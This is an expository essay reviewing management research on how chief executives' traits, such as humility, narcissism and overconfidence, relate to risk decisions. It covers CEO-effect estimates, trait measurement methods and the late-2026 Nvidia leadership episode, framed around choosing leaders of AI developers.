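# Which leader traits predict sound risk decisions, and what this means for choosing the leaders of AI developers

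## What is being asked about leaders and risk?

Since the 1980s, management researchers have studied whether a chief executive's character affects what a company does and how well it performs. Most of their work concerns ordinary business choices such as acquisitions, research budgets and borrowing. The question is harder for AI developers, meaning the companies that train AI systems at or near the most capable level. Their chief executives have to decide whether to release, delay or halt a new system, a choice that came up repeatedly in 2026. The worst result of a wrong release is unlikely but impossible to undo.

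Suppose an AI developer has just finished training a system. Most of the test results look fine, but a few are odd, and the staff who found them cannot tell whether the fault lies in the test or the system. Releasing the system would bring in revenue and a lead over rivals. Delay costs money every week, and if nothing bad ever happens, nobody can show that the delay prevented anything. Most of the people a serious failure would hurt neither work for the company nor own its shares.

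One question is whether it helps to know what sort of person is making the decision. Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the business school IMD, argued that it does in an opinion piece for the school, *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023). He wrote that narcissism and overconfidence can help in ordinary technology firms, where the downside is a failed company and lost investments, but become dangerous where a bad decision could be catastrophic. He drew a comparison with the psychological screening of people who handle nuclear weapons. Watkins had no data on AI developers, and the research he drew on concerns ordinary firms.

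### The traits

A trait is a fairly stable tendency in how a person thinks and behaves, which others can rate or infer. Humility here means seeing oneself accurately, valuing others' strengths and being open to correction. *The role of humility in Chief Executive Officers* (Brunzel and Ebsen, 2022), a review of 17 studies, starts from a longer list by the psychologist June Tangney, which includes admitting mistakes and gaps in knowledge and staying open to contradictory information. Humility does not include a low opinion of oneself. Tangney thought that keeping both one's talents and deficits in mind takes a good deal of self-esteem.

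Charisma is influence over followers through values, symbols and emotion. In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) criticized researchers for defining the term badly and relying too much on questionnaires. Many studies measure only whether other people find the leader charismatic, and people who know a company is thriving may see charisma in whoever runs it.

Narcissism is an inflated view of oneself together with a need for admiration, which sets it apart from confidence. In these studies it is a matter of degree, and a high score is not a clinical diagnosis. Fortune (2024) reported on research in which narcissistic chief executives tended to keep board discussions of risk-taking positive in tone, especially when they also chaired the board. Confidence alone would not explain this, since a confident leader can still let the board hear the case against a plan.

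Overconfidence means believing one's prospects, ability or knowledge to be better than the evidence warrants. A leader can be overconfident about one of these and not another. For example, she might judge her own skill fairly and still put the chance of a failure at 1 per cent when the evidence points to 5. Overconfidence also differs from high confidence. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘My way’?* (2022) describes a study of 106 chief executives of listed American companies. The study's lead author, Christian Resick, distinguished confident leaders, who adjust to feedback, from overconfident ones, who start to disregard it.

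Psychologists also group narcissism with three other traits in the "dark tetrad": psychopathy (roughly, callousness and poor impulse control), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation) and sadism (pleasure in others' suffering). Writers on business use "dark" more loosely. Watkins's list for IMD includes overconfident risk-taking and abusiveness but omits psychopathy and sadism.

Whether a person can be both humble and narcissistic depends partly on how researchers define humility. Brunzel and Ebsen found two studies that measured both traits in leaders, and the traits were not significantly correlated in either. In one of them, humility was associated with a more innovative company culture only where the chief executive was also high in narcissism. But Brunzel and Ebsen also report a correlation of −0.69, in a sample of the general population, between narcissism and scores on a questionnaire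 that measures honesty and humility together. On the definition used here, a leader may crave applause and still accept correction, and a low narcissism score is not enough to conclude that a leader listens.

### Humility, modesty, a low profile and caution

Boards, journalists and some researchers confuse humility with three other things. As a result, a board that wants someone open to correction could hire someone who is merely quiet.

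Modesty in public is a way of talking about oneself and one's achievements. A summary from the University of South Carolina describes a 2016 study by Ridge and Ingram of modesty in earnings calls, the quarterly conferences in which executives answer analysts' questions. Modest talk was associated with a short-term rise in the share price and better financial results over the next quarter. The researchers attributed the modesty more to a culture shared by the top managers than to any one person's character, and they left open how it affects risk-taking. A modest tone on a call may come from humility or from practice.

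Having a low profile is different from being humble. A leader can be in the news every week because her company is, and still change her mind readily when an engineer shows her an error, while a recluse can ignore everyone. Walton College's *The Nature of the Humble CEO* contrasts the humble chief executive with "grandiose, high-profile" ones, as if fame and self-importance always went together.

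Caution is a preference for smaller risks, and there is direct evidence that it differs from humility. *When Humility Meets Urgency*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, covers 362 chief executives at 191 established firms. The humbler the chief executive, the more investments the firm made in digital ventures the following year. The link was stronger where the top team lacked digital experience or new digital competitors were entering the industry. The researchers' explanation is that humble leaders admit what their firm lacks and look outside for it. The result is an association, and a stake in a start-up can lose no more than it cost, so the study doesn't show how the same people would treat a potentially unlimited loss. It does count against equating humility with timidity. Researchers also study risk aversion separately. Warwick Business School reports that corporate risk-taking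 is about eight per cent lower where the chief executive's spouse is markedly more risk-averse.

A cautious leader tends to delay the release whatever the tests show. A humble leader delays it if the test results or the testers give a reason to, and otherwise may well go ahead.

### What makes a risk decision sound

A risk decision is sound if it weighs the information available at the time, including unwelcome information and harm to outsiders, regardless of the outcome. The hardest part of applying this definition is judging the decision separately from its outcome.

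Imagine a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Its expected value is the sum of each result multiplied by its probability:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5

A leader who declines gets zero, which is far better than the average result of accepting, −40.5. But on average, nineteen of every twenty leaders who accept finish 10 ahead, so anyone who ranks leaders by results will put those nineteen above all the leaders who declined. A leader who takes the gamble once a year has about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for ten years, and the chance of at least one disaster passes 50 per cent only in the fourteenth year. The risk of a rare and very large loss is called tail risk, and ordinary yearly results seldom reveal it.

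The example gives the chance of disaster, but in real life someone has to estimate it. With these stakes the gamble breaks even when that chance is about 1 in 100. At 5 per cent it is a terrible bet, while at half a per cent it is worth about 5 on average, so a leader who refused it would be giving something up. The decision therefore depends on the estimate, and past results can't settle it, because a few releases without a disaster would be likely at either probability. The estimate has to come from tests, arguments and the opinions of staff. Overconfidence would distort it, and openness to correction might make it more accurate.

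People still judge decisions by their results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

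The original sample of twenty students was tiny, but the finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and showed each person only one version, so that nobody could match their answer to an earlier one. Participants rated decisions between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher when they succeeded than when they failed, a large effect by the usual conventions. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher.

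Baron and Hershey acknowledged that outcomes are some evidence of whether a decision was good. Someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a first hint of a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, much as they can learn what is in an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it. A catastrophe that happens once or never provides no such series, so an assessor has to look at the decision itself: which warnings reached the leader, who had the chance to object, how likely the leader thought a catastrophe was, and what harm the leader thought it would do to outsiders.

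### How a trait could reach a decision

Traits are useful for choosing a leader only if they affect the leader's decisions. The standard account of how they do is upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out in *Upper Echelons* (1984). They proposed that the characteristics of top managers partly predict an organisation's strategic choices and performance. Many theorists at the time thought that organisations were too inert, and their surroundings too constraining, for individual managers to matter much.

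They started from bounded rationality, the idea that people lack the knowledge and mental capacity to work out the best choice in a complicated situation. Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, lay out the steps from there, which the leader with the odd test results can illustrate. Her field of vision is limited, so if she rarely talks to the testing staff, she may never see the odd results. Her perception is selective, so she takes in some of the forty pages that reach her and skims the rest. Then she interprets what she has taken in, and the same anomaly can look like noise to one leader and a warning to another. She chooses based on that interpretation, and the company acts on her choice. A trait can affect any of these steps. Humility might widen the field of vision, because people bring bad news to a leader who takes it well, while overconfidence would have more effect on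 interpretation.

Hambrick and Mason did not rank the traits. They mostly used age, education and career history as stand-ins for psychology, because executives seldom take personality tests. Studies of personality came later. They also expected the characteristics of the whole top team to predict results better than the chief executive's alone, and researchers still disagree about that.

Bekos and Chari describe conditions that weaken or strengthen the link between leader and organisation. The link requires managerial discretion, which is managers' freedom to act within the limits set by owners, the board, the law and the market. For example, top managers' characteristics influenced strategy more in the computer industry than in natural gas. Heavy job demands may strengthen the link, because leaders who are short of time fall back on habit and disposition.

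Causation can also run the other way. A board that has already decided to move fast may hire a bold leader to do it, and an outsider will then attribute the strategy to the leader. This matching of leaders to organisations is a persistent problem throughout the field.

### Four kinds of outcome

Researchers testing whether a trait makes for better leadership have to choose a result to measure: profit (often return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the company owns), share price, volatility (how much results swing from year to year) or harm to others.

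Different measures of performance can lead to different conclusions about the same leaders. Bekos and Chari describe a study by Chatterjee and Hambrick in which firms under narcissistic chief executives had bigger wins and bigger losses than other firms, but no significant difference in overall performance. A researcher who looked only at average profit would have concluded that narcissism made no difference. Another study, in Brunzel and Ebsen's review, linked humble chief executives to better stock-market returns but found no link to return on assets.

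Measuring the volatility of a leader's results would not reveal the danger of the gamble above before the disaster. A leader who accepts it every year gains exactly 10 each time until the disaster, so her results do not vary before then.

Harm to others is a separate problem because the company may not bear it. Suppose that of the 1,000 lost in the bad case, 900 falls on outsiders, and the company loses 100 and fails. The company's own expected value is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or +4.5, so the bet is good for shareholders even though it is very bad for the world. A leader who took it would score well even on a perfect measure of long-run profit.

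Most of the literature measures profit, share price or volatility. According to Bekos and Chari, upper echelons research defines organisational performance as profitability, variation in profitability, growth and survival. "Risk" usually has a similarly commercial meaning. In the study described by Cambridge Judge Business School, it meant spending on research and equipment, long-term debt, and how far a firm's strategy departed from its industry's norm. These are risks a company takes with its investors' money. Only a smaller body of work, on fraud and accidents, deals with harm to people who never agreed to bear the risk.

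## How much does it matter who leads?

There would be little point in studying chief executives' traits if companies performed much the same whoever ran them. The CEO effect is the share of differences in organisational results that researchers attribute to the chief executive. Most estimates for American companies lie between about 10 and 25 per cent, and researchers disagree about how much of that is luck.

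### Splitting profits into parts

The usual method is variance decomposition. A researcher collects yearly profits, normally return on assets, for many firms and treats each figure as a sum of parts. Suppose a firm earns 12 per cent in a year, against an average of 8 across all firms and years. The year was good for everybody (+1), the industry is a profitable one (+2), the firm usually does a little worse than its industry (−1), and it does better under its present chief executive than under the others it has had (+1.5). That leaves 0.5 unexplained:

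8 + 1 + 2 − 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 12

Researchers estimate these parts by running a regression with an indicator for each year, industry, firm and chief executive, often adding them in that order. Each set of indicators explains more of the variance, the average squared distance of the profit figures from their mean. The CEO effect is the additional variance explained by the chief executive indicators when they are added last.

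The order in which a method enters factors such as the firm and the leader matters because their effects overlap. If one person ran a firm for the whole period, the data can't separate her effect from the firm's, and a method that enters the firm first attributes the combined effect to the firm.

*Leadership and Organizational Performance* (Lieberson and O'Connor, 1972) gave the classic early estimate. It followed 167 large American corporations for twenty years and attributed about 14.5 per cent of the variance in profit margins to changes of leader, less than it attributed to either the industry or the company. *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports that later estimates are also most often near 15 per cent.

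Other studies put the effect higher or lower. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) examined 60 years of American data, with more than 18,000 yearly results, and found that the CEO effect had grown substantially over the decades. They suggested that this growth was part of the reason Americans had come to see chief executives as more important. In *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, Hambrick and Quigley (2013) refined the standard method to take better account of each leader's circumstances and found a much larger effect than usual. The paper's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one later attempt to repeat the work, in which Keller and colleagues (2022) used a much larger sample and again found a high CEO effect.

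At the low end, *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) estimated the effects of 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017. The average effect was 9.8 per cent for chief executives and 7.4 per cent for the other managers, a difference that was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Managers appointed by the current chief executive mattered more than those she had inherited, and the gap widened the longer she stayed. Some of a leader's influence therefore seems to come through the people she appoints.

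Because variance is in squared units, 15 per cent of it is a larger effect than it sounds. The square root of 0.15 is about 0.39, so if firms' returns on assets have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, chief executives' contributions have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. If the 15 per cent estimate is right, a chief executive who is better than average by that much would earn a company with $10 billion in assets about $390 million more a year.

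### How much of the effect is luck?

In *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects* (2014), Markus Fitza, then at Texas A&M University, asked how large the effect of chief executives on firm performance would have to be to rule out chance. He used data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012 and concluded that most of the performance credited to chief executives could be due to things outside their control (Carrier Management, 2015).

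To see the problem, suppose every firm's yearly profit is a random draw with variance σ², whoever is in charge. Over twenty years, one firm's squared deviations from the overall mean add up to about 20σ².

If firms do not really differ and each year's result is a random draw with variance σ², a firm's twenty-year average will still differ from the general mean by chance. The average of n draws has a variance of σ²/n, so the squared difference will be about σ²/20. Firm indicators will therefore seem to "explain" 1/20 of the variance in yearly results.

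Now give the firm four chief executives, who serve five years each. Each one's average rests on only five draws, so its squared distance from the mean is about σ²/5. Over twenty years that comes to 4σ², or 4/20 of the variance. The firm indicators already accounted for 1/20 of it, so adding the chief executives raises the explained variance by:

4/20 − 1/20 = 3/20 = 15 per cent

Five years are too few for good and bad luck to cancel out, and whatever is left over appears in the regression as an effect of the leader. Shorter tenures make this worse. If ten chief executives served two years each, the same noise would produce a CEO effect of 45 per cent. Real tenures are often short. In the sample that Bolinger and colleagues used, just over half of the chief executives left within four years.

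The example's 15 per cent matches the typical published estimate partly by coincidence, because real firms don't change leaders on a fixed schedule. Still, a raw CEO effect of 15 per cent, calculated this way, is not evidence that leaders matter.

Quigley and Graffin replied that the older method was at fault. They used a multilevel model, which accounts for the differences among chief executives' averages that would arise by chance. In the example, the variance among those averages within a firm is τ² + σ²/5, where τ² stands for real differences between leaders. The model estimates σ² from the variation within each leader's tenure and subtracts σ²/5, which leaves an estimate of τ². Quigley and Graffin found a CEO effect of 0.1 per cent in simulated data and about 22 per cent in real company accounts. The second figure is close to what Quigley and Hambrick had found with the same kind of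 model.

That deals with luck that changes from year to year. But Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that his conclusion holds even with the more advanced method, once one makes more realistic assumptions about how chance affects firms. For instance, luck can last. A drug company that stumbles on a successful compound earns money from it for years, and if those years fall within one person's tenure, profits will be steady during the tenure and different before and after it. A skilled leader would produce the same pattern. Boards also tend to replace leaders after bad years, so changes of leader and changes of fortune often coincide for reasons unrelated to the new leader's ability.

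Researchers cannot fully separate skill from lasting luck using profits alone, however much they refine the arithmetic. The 22 per cent is best read as an estimate of everything that changed when the chief executive changed, including some luck. To isolate the leader's effect, researchers need a change of leader that happened for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

### Nvidia's share price in November 2026

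On 12 November 2026 Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips on which AI systems run, announced that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive with immediate effect. According to Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026), the shares fell 14.3 per cent during the day and closed 4.34 per cent down, and the company lost about $182 billion in market value. That loss may not be a good measure of what investors thought Huang was worth to the company.

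But a lot of other bad news reached investors at about the same time. The day before, Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, already blamed the falling price on a board investigation into Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation figures. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns* also listed two analysts' downgrades and a shareholder lawsuit. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Huang was passing information to Beijing. Huang told staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife and apologised, and China denied the spying allegations. Business Today's *Nvidia shares crash over 10% after Jensen Huang's exit* noted that shares in Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by about a fifth on the day of the resignation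 after a disappointing forecast. Some of this would have hurt Nvidia's shares even if Huang had stayed.

The fall on the day could also understate his importance, because investors had seen the resignation coming. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 11 November that the board was preparing to remove him, and investors who sold after that report would not have contributed to the fall on the day of the announcement.

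On 17 November the board's chair told investors that it did not intend to reinstate Huang. Nvidia reported record revenue the same day, yet its shares kept falling. That week the Nasdaq-100 lost 10 per cent and Reuters reported that the American securities regulator was examining Nvidia's accounting, according to RMF24's *Gwałtowne spadki na Wall Street. Najgorszy tydzień od pandemii*. But on 23 November Nvidia announced Huang's return. The shares rose 31.48 per cent that day, from $125.53 to $165.05, a gain that IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Lost $2.75T in 45 Days, Then Shares Surged 31%* (2026) valued at roughly $950 billion.

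So the market seemed to value Huang at $182 billion when he left and at about five times as much eleven days later. Neither figure isolates his value to the company. The announcement of his return also carried news about Nvidia's standing with the government. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) reported that the board said input from senior officials had satisfied it that his return posed no national security risk, and that President Trump claimed a government investigation had exonerated Huang. The S&P 500 had also risen by nearly 5 per cent by noon. Subtracting the market's gain from Nvidia's would not isolate Huang's value either, because Nvidia is big enough to move the index and its recovery lifted other technology shares.

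The board's inquiry and several official investigations were still under way in early December, after Huang's return. According to Mint's *Who will replace Jensen Huang?* (2026), the shares opened at $146 when he testified before a Senate committee. That was lower than their close on the day he resigned. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had found a "material weakness" in its controls over financial reporting. Even without these complications, the share price would have shown only how investors expected one person to affect profits, not how he made decisions about risk.

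### Moves, hospital stays and deaths

Studying many departures together reduces the problem, since unrelated news should be good about as often as it is bad. Quigley et al. (2017) did this with unexpected deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009, which boards could not have timed to suit the business. Share prices reacted more strongly to later deaths than to earlier ones. Investors had evidently come to believe that the choice of chief executive mattered more, though they could have been wrong.

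In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tracked top executives who moved from one large American firm to another, and looked at the firms' decisions as well as their profits. If a company starts making many acquisitions soon after hiring someone whose last company did the same, the habit may have come with the person. They found such personal patterns in investment, borrowing, organisational practices and performance. Executives with MBAs tended to be more aggressive, and those from older generations more conservative. These findings are more useful for predicting how a leader will handle risk than a CEO effect on profits, because they suggest that people keep their style of decision-making when they change jobs.

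However, boards that already want acquisitions could produce the same pattern by hiring people who have made them. C. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by looking at firms that lost a chief executive for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as death or illness. If each leader imposes a personal style, these firms' policies should have shifted unusually far when a new one arrived, but they did not. Policies did shift by an unusual amount after other kinds of departure, including dismissals, and Fee and his co-authors took this as a sign that boards had chosen new leaders with the change in mind.

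Their result weakens the idea that a company's direction depends on who happens to get the job, but leaders' styles could still have real effects that boards anticipate when hiring. If so, a board could choose a careful leader to get a careful company, or just as easily choose one who would favor speed, and an outsider would learn mostly about the board from the leader's traits.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) keeps the match between leader and company constant by linking the hospital records of Danish chief executives to their firms' accounts. An illness removes the leader temporarily, while the company, its board and its strategy stay the same. Profitability and investment were lower while the chief executive was in hospital. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend heavily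 on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal effects that Bolinger and colleagues found.

This is good evidence that chief executives do something their companies need. But it compares having a leader at work with having her away. A company could suffer badly from her absence yet do equally well under any of a dozen competent people, so the evidence doesn't show how much two candidates differ, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know.

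Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken came closer to that comparison with national leaders in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They collected cases since the Second World War in which a leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident, and compared the country's economic growth before and after. These deaths changed who was in charge at times unrelated to the economy. Growth shifted more than it normally does over such periods. The effect appeared mainly in autocracies, where leaders faced few constraints, and there was no clear effect in democracies.

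### Freedom to act

Constraints matter for companies too. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein developed the idea of managerial discretion, or a leader's freedom to act, in 1987 to reconcile the view that leaders shape organisations with the view that they hardly can. They argued that discretion depends on the organisation, its surroundings and the leader, who may not notice all the options she has. The CEO effect should be larger where leaders have more discretion.

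Differences between countries fit this idea. When Craig Crossland and Hambrick compared large firms in the United States, Germany and Japan, they found the largest CEO effect in the United States, where law and custom give chief executives the most freedom. Quigley et al. (2021) say evidence is growing that the effect depends on the national setting. The pattern across industries is harder to interpret. Bolinger and colleagues found the largest CEO effect in mining and minerals, nearly twice as large as in food or services, though mining is not known for giving managers much freedom. Metal prices can stay high or low for years, and the researchers' equation had no separate term for the year, so they could have counted the effects of a long boom as part of the CEO effect.

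Formal rules are only a rough guide to how much freedom a leader has. Huang owned about 3.5 per cent of Nvidia and had no shares with extra votes, so the board could remove him at any time, as IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* pointed out. The board accepted his resignation, then took him back within two weeks under public pressure from the president and other technology leaders. At some AI developers, founders have more formal control than Huang did.

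The right leader also depends on the company's situation. *A Review of Recent Research on CEOs' Influence on Firm Performance* (McDonald, Khanna and Cavich, 2015) describes a study by Chen and Hambrick of American companies that had swung suddenly from satisfactory results to losses. Replacing the chief executive worked better when the old leader suited the situation badly and the new one suited it well, for example when a company with severe losses brought in an outsider. Earlier research had found little support for the common belief that replacement alone is enough to rescue such a company. An average CEO effect hides the role of fit because it combines replacements that helped with those that made no difference or did harm.

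### Filtered and unfiltered leaders

All these estimates describe the leaders whom organisations chose. If a selection process lets through only people who think alike, replacing one with another will change little. Researchers will then measure a small leader effect, even if the job carries enormous power and an unusual person in it might change a great deal.

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda proposed a theory that divides leaders into filtered and unfiltered. Filtered leaders have had long careers inside the system, where colleagues and superiors could observe them for years and block those who seemed unsuitable. The remaining candidates resemble one another, so it matters little which of them gets the top job. Unfiltered leaders get there by a shorter route, such as inheritance, fame or a sudden crisis, and the people who choose them know much less about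 them. Mukunda expected unfiltered leaders to vary more, and so to turn up more often among both the best and the worst, but he did not claim that they are worse on average.

He tested this on American presidents, using historians' rankings, and found the unfiltered ones more often near the top and bottom. His example of an unfiltered leader who succeeded is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress. The small number of presidents, fewer than fifty, weakens the test, as does historians' tendency to judge them by how events turned out. Crises may also explain part of the pattern, by making voters more willing to take a chance on an outsider and giving whoever wins an opportunity to be remembered as great or terrible.

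If Mukunda is right about the variation, who leads matters most for tail risk. Suppose filtered and unfiltered leaders are equally good on average and their quality follows a bell curve, but the curve for unfiltered leaders is twice as wide. If a disastrous leader is one who falls at least three of the filtered group's standard deviations below the average, about 1 filtered leader in 740 would be disastrous, compared with 1 unfiltered leader in 15. Brilliant leaders would be more common in the unfiltered group by the same factor. That might be a fair trade in an ordinary business, where investors can spread their money over many firms, but it is a poor one where a single disaster can't be undone.

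Filtering does not guarantee good judgement about risk. A company that promotes people for hitting sales targets will end up with leaders who all care about sales, and if they all underestimate the same danger, choosing a different one will not help. Founders usually reach the top without having been filtered for the job, although investors and colleagues may get to know them well later.

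## How are leaders' traits measured and tied to results?

Chief executives seldom agree to take personality tests, and few people would admit to arrogance on one. So researchers mostly estimate traits indirectly, from colleagues' reports, public appearances, or how leaders handle their own money. These methods often give conflicting estimates. Even a well-measured trait can correlate with good results without causing them.

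### Ratings by colleagues

The most direct way to measure a leader's traits is to ask people who work with the leader. In *Leader expressed humility*, Silard, Miao and colleagues pooled studies in which followers rated a leader's humility, using a definition close to the one given earlier. They left out studies that used other definitions, because researchers had used "leader humility" to mean several different things, including a general disposition to be honest and unassuming.

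Colleagues see what outsiders can't, such as how a leader reacts to bad news in a meeting. But they report only how she behaves towards them, and some depend on her for their jobs. Their answers are also much harder to get at very large companies than at small ones. University of South Carolina's *Do Humble CEOs Matter?* describes a survey of chief executives and finance chiefs at 105 private computer companies, all with fewer than 500 employees.

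When the same people rate both the leader and the results, the two ratings can also correlate even if the leader had no effect. An employee who is happy at work, for example, may give high marks to both. Jensen, Potočnik and Chaudhry (2020), in *A mixed-methods study of CEO transformational leadership and firm performance*, note that earlier reviews found that inspiring leadership was linked much more weakly to financial results than to people's opinions of performance.

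### Ratings from video and press coverage

Outside raters avoid some of these problems. Texas Tech University (2019) describes a study that measured humility in 185 chief executives of S&P 500 companies using their speech and mannerisms in publicly available videos. Zhu and Chen had two psychologists watch 76 video interviews with 24 chief executives and rate the executives' narcissism using items from a standard questionnaire. The psychologists' ratings largely agreed.

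Such raters don't work for the leader, and they can apply the same standard to everyone. However, they are watching someone who has prepared for the camera, and a media coach can teach a humble manner. A leader's public manner may be the right thing to measure in a study of how investors react to her, but it is weaker evidence of how she would treat a worried engineer in private.

Jensen and colleagues instead compiled profiles of 42 chief executives from newspapers and business magazines, removed the names, and asked three judges with a background in organisational psychology to rate them. The judges agreed least about "idealized influence", the part of the rating closest to charisma, where only about 19 per cent of the variation in a single judge's scores reflected differences between the leaders. The profiles also still contained the opinions of journalists, who knew how each company was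 doing when they wrote about its leader.

### Language analysis

Computers can score leaders' words for signs of a trait. *CEO Humility and Corporate Social Irresponsibility* introduced a measure of humility based on automated indicators from earnings call transcripts and applied it to 275 chief executives at 197 Fortune 500 firms between 2002 and 2015.

Software applies the same rule to every transcript, and because companies hold earnings calls every quarter, researchers can follow one person for years. But communications staff and lawyers often help prepare what executives say. Executives' answers to analysts' questions are probably more revealing than their opening statements, but transcripts of the most important conversations about risk are not published.

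### The narcissism index

Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick created the best-known unobtrusive measure, an estimate of a trait from traces that a person leaves behind, for *It's all about me* (2007). They studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies, using four kinds of evidence:

- **Photograph:** A chief executive who appeared alone in the annual report, in a picture larger than half a page, scored four points. A smaller picture alone scored three, a picture with other executives two, and no picture one.
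- **Press prominence:** The researchers counted how often the company's press releases named the chief executive, per thousand words.
- **Pronouns:** They counted first-person singular pronouns, such as "I" and "me", in interviews.
- **Relative pay:** They divided the chief executive's pay by that of the second-highest-paid executive, separately for cash and for shares and other non-cash pay.

The researchers chose these measures because they assumed that narcissists want attention and think they deserve far more than their colleagues. They combined the measures into an index by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average and taking the mean. As a check, five financial analysts rated the narcissism of 39 of the chief executives. Their ratings correlated with the index at 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

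Later checks were much less encouraging. In an online simulation, 601 people played the head of a large company and chose their own photograph, pay and press quotations. An index built from those choices had a correlation of only 0.26 with a standard narcissism questionnaire. Among 97 real managing directors in Germany, the correlation was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. The parts of the index were also only weakly related, so someone who chose a large photograph was not much more likely to choose high relative pay. Choosing a photograph in a simulation differs from approving a real annual report, but there are similar signs in the archival data. Of 43 studies that used measures of this kind, only six reported that the parts of their measure were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum standard.

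Each part also has other possible causes. A designer may choose the photograph, a board sets the pay, and a company with a famous founder has commercial reasons to mention her in press releases. Most later researchers dropped the pronouns, in some cases because that part fitted poorly with the others.

The index also works only for the top executive. Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024), in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, built a version for other executives from LinkedIn profiles and used it in a study of 12,791 executives. It counts pictures of the executive, words in the "About" section, and the jobs, skills and credentials listed. Narcissists may well write longer profiles, but executives may also list many credentials because they have earned many.

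### Late exercise of share options

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for signs of overconfidence in how chief executives manage their own wealth. A share option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the share trades at $140, exercising the option brings in $40. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on one company, so a cautious person would normally exercise valuable options early and spread the money elsewhere. Someone who keeps them until they expire is betting that the shares will rise further.

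Malmendier and Tate's "Longholder" measure, described in *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), classifies a chief executive as overconfident if she ever began an option's final year still holding it, with the share price at least 40 per cent above the exercise price. The threshold comes from a model of a fairly risk-averse executive with 67 per cent of her wealth in company shares.

This measure has an advantage over photographs and speeches because the executive risks her own money. But Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, list several reasons other than overconfidence for holding on. She may mind risk less than the model assumes, want to defer tax, have hedged her holdings elsewhere, know something good about the company, or have been told by the board not to sell. Malmendier and Tate considered such explanations, including inside knowledge, and argued that they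 don't account for the pattern.

The classification also depends on which database is used. Malmendier and Tate calculated the measure from two databases, and both versions classified about 40 per cent of chief executives as overconfident, but the correlation between them was only 0.56. The versions should have been identical if the records were complete and executives never let valuable options lapse. The measure also works only if the share price has risen, since nobody can hold a valuable option after the shares have collapsed. Finally, it measures optimism about the share price, and an executive who is optimistic about that is not necessarily optimistic about the chance that a product will kill someone.

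Other researchers count how often a company's earnings forecasts turn out too high. A very narrow forecast range may instead indicate too much certainty, even when the forecasts are not too high on average.

### Assessment interviews

Kaplan and colleagues compared the option measure with interview-based assessments, which examine candidates much more directly. The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs, generally for about four hours each, asking about their lives from childhood onwards and for specific examples of what they had done. The interviewer then wrote a 20-to-40-page report and graded the candidate on 30 characteristics, including listening skills and openness to criticism.

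These assessments usually took place before the candidate became a chief executive, so later results could not influence the grades. The interviewers had no financial stake in whether the candidate got the job. Candidates could still tailor their answers to get hired. Kaplan and colleagues reply that asking for detailed examples makes faking harder, and that grades based on faked answers would not predict careers as well as these did. But a persuasive candidate might impress both the interviewer and the people who later hire her, so getting hired doesn't prove that the interviewer judged her correctly.

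Only 67 of the candidates went on to run public companies, and nine of them counted as overconfident under the option measure. On average, those nine had received lower grades for listening, openness to criticism and several other qualities. This gives the option measure some support, but nine people is a very small sample, and the interviewers never graded overconfidence itself.

### What can go wrong between trait and result

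If companies whose leaders score higher on a well-measured trait are more profitable, several things other than the leaders' influence could explain the link.

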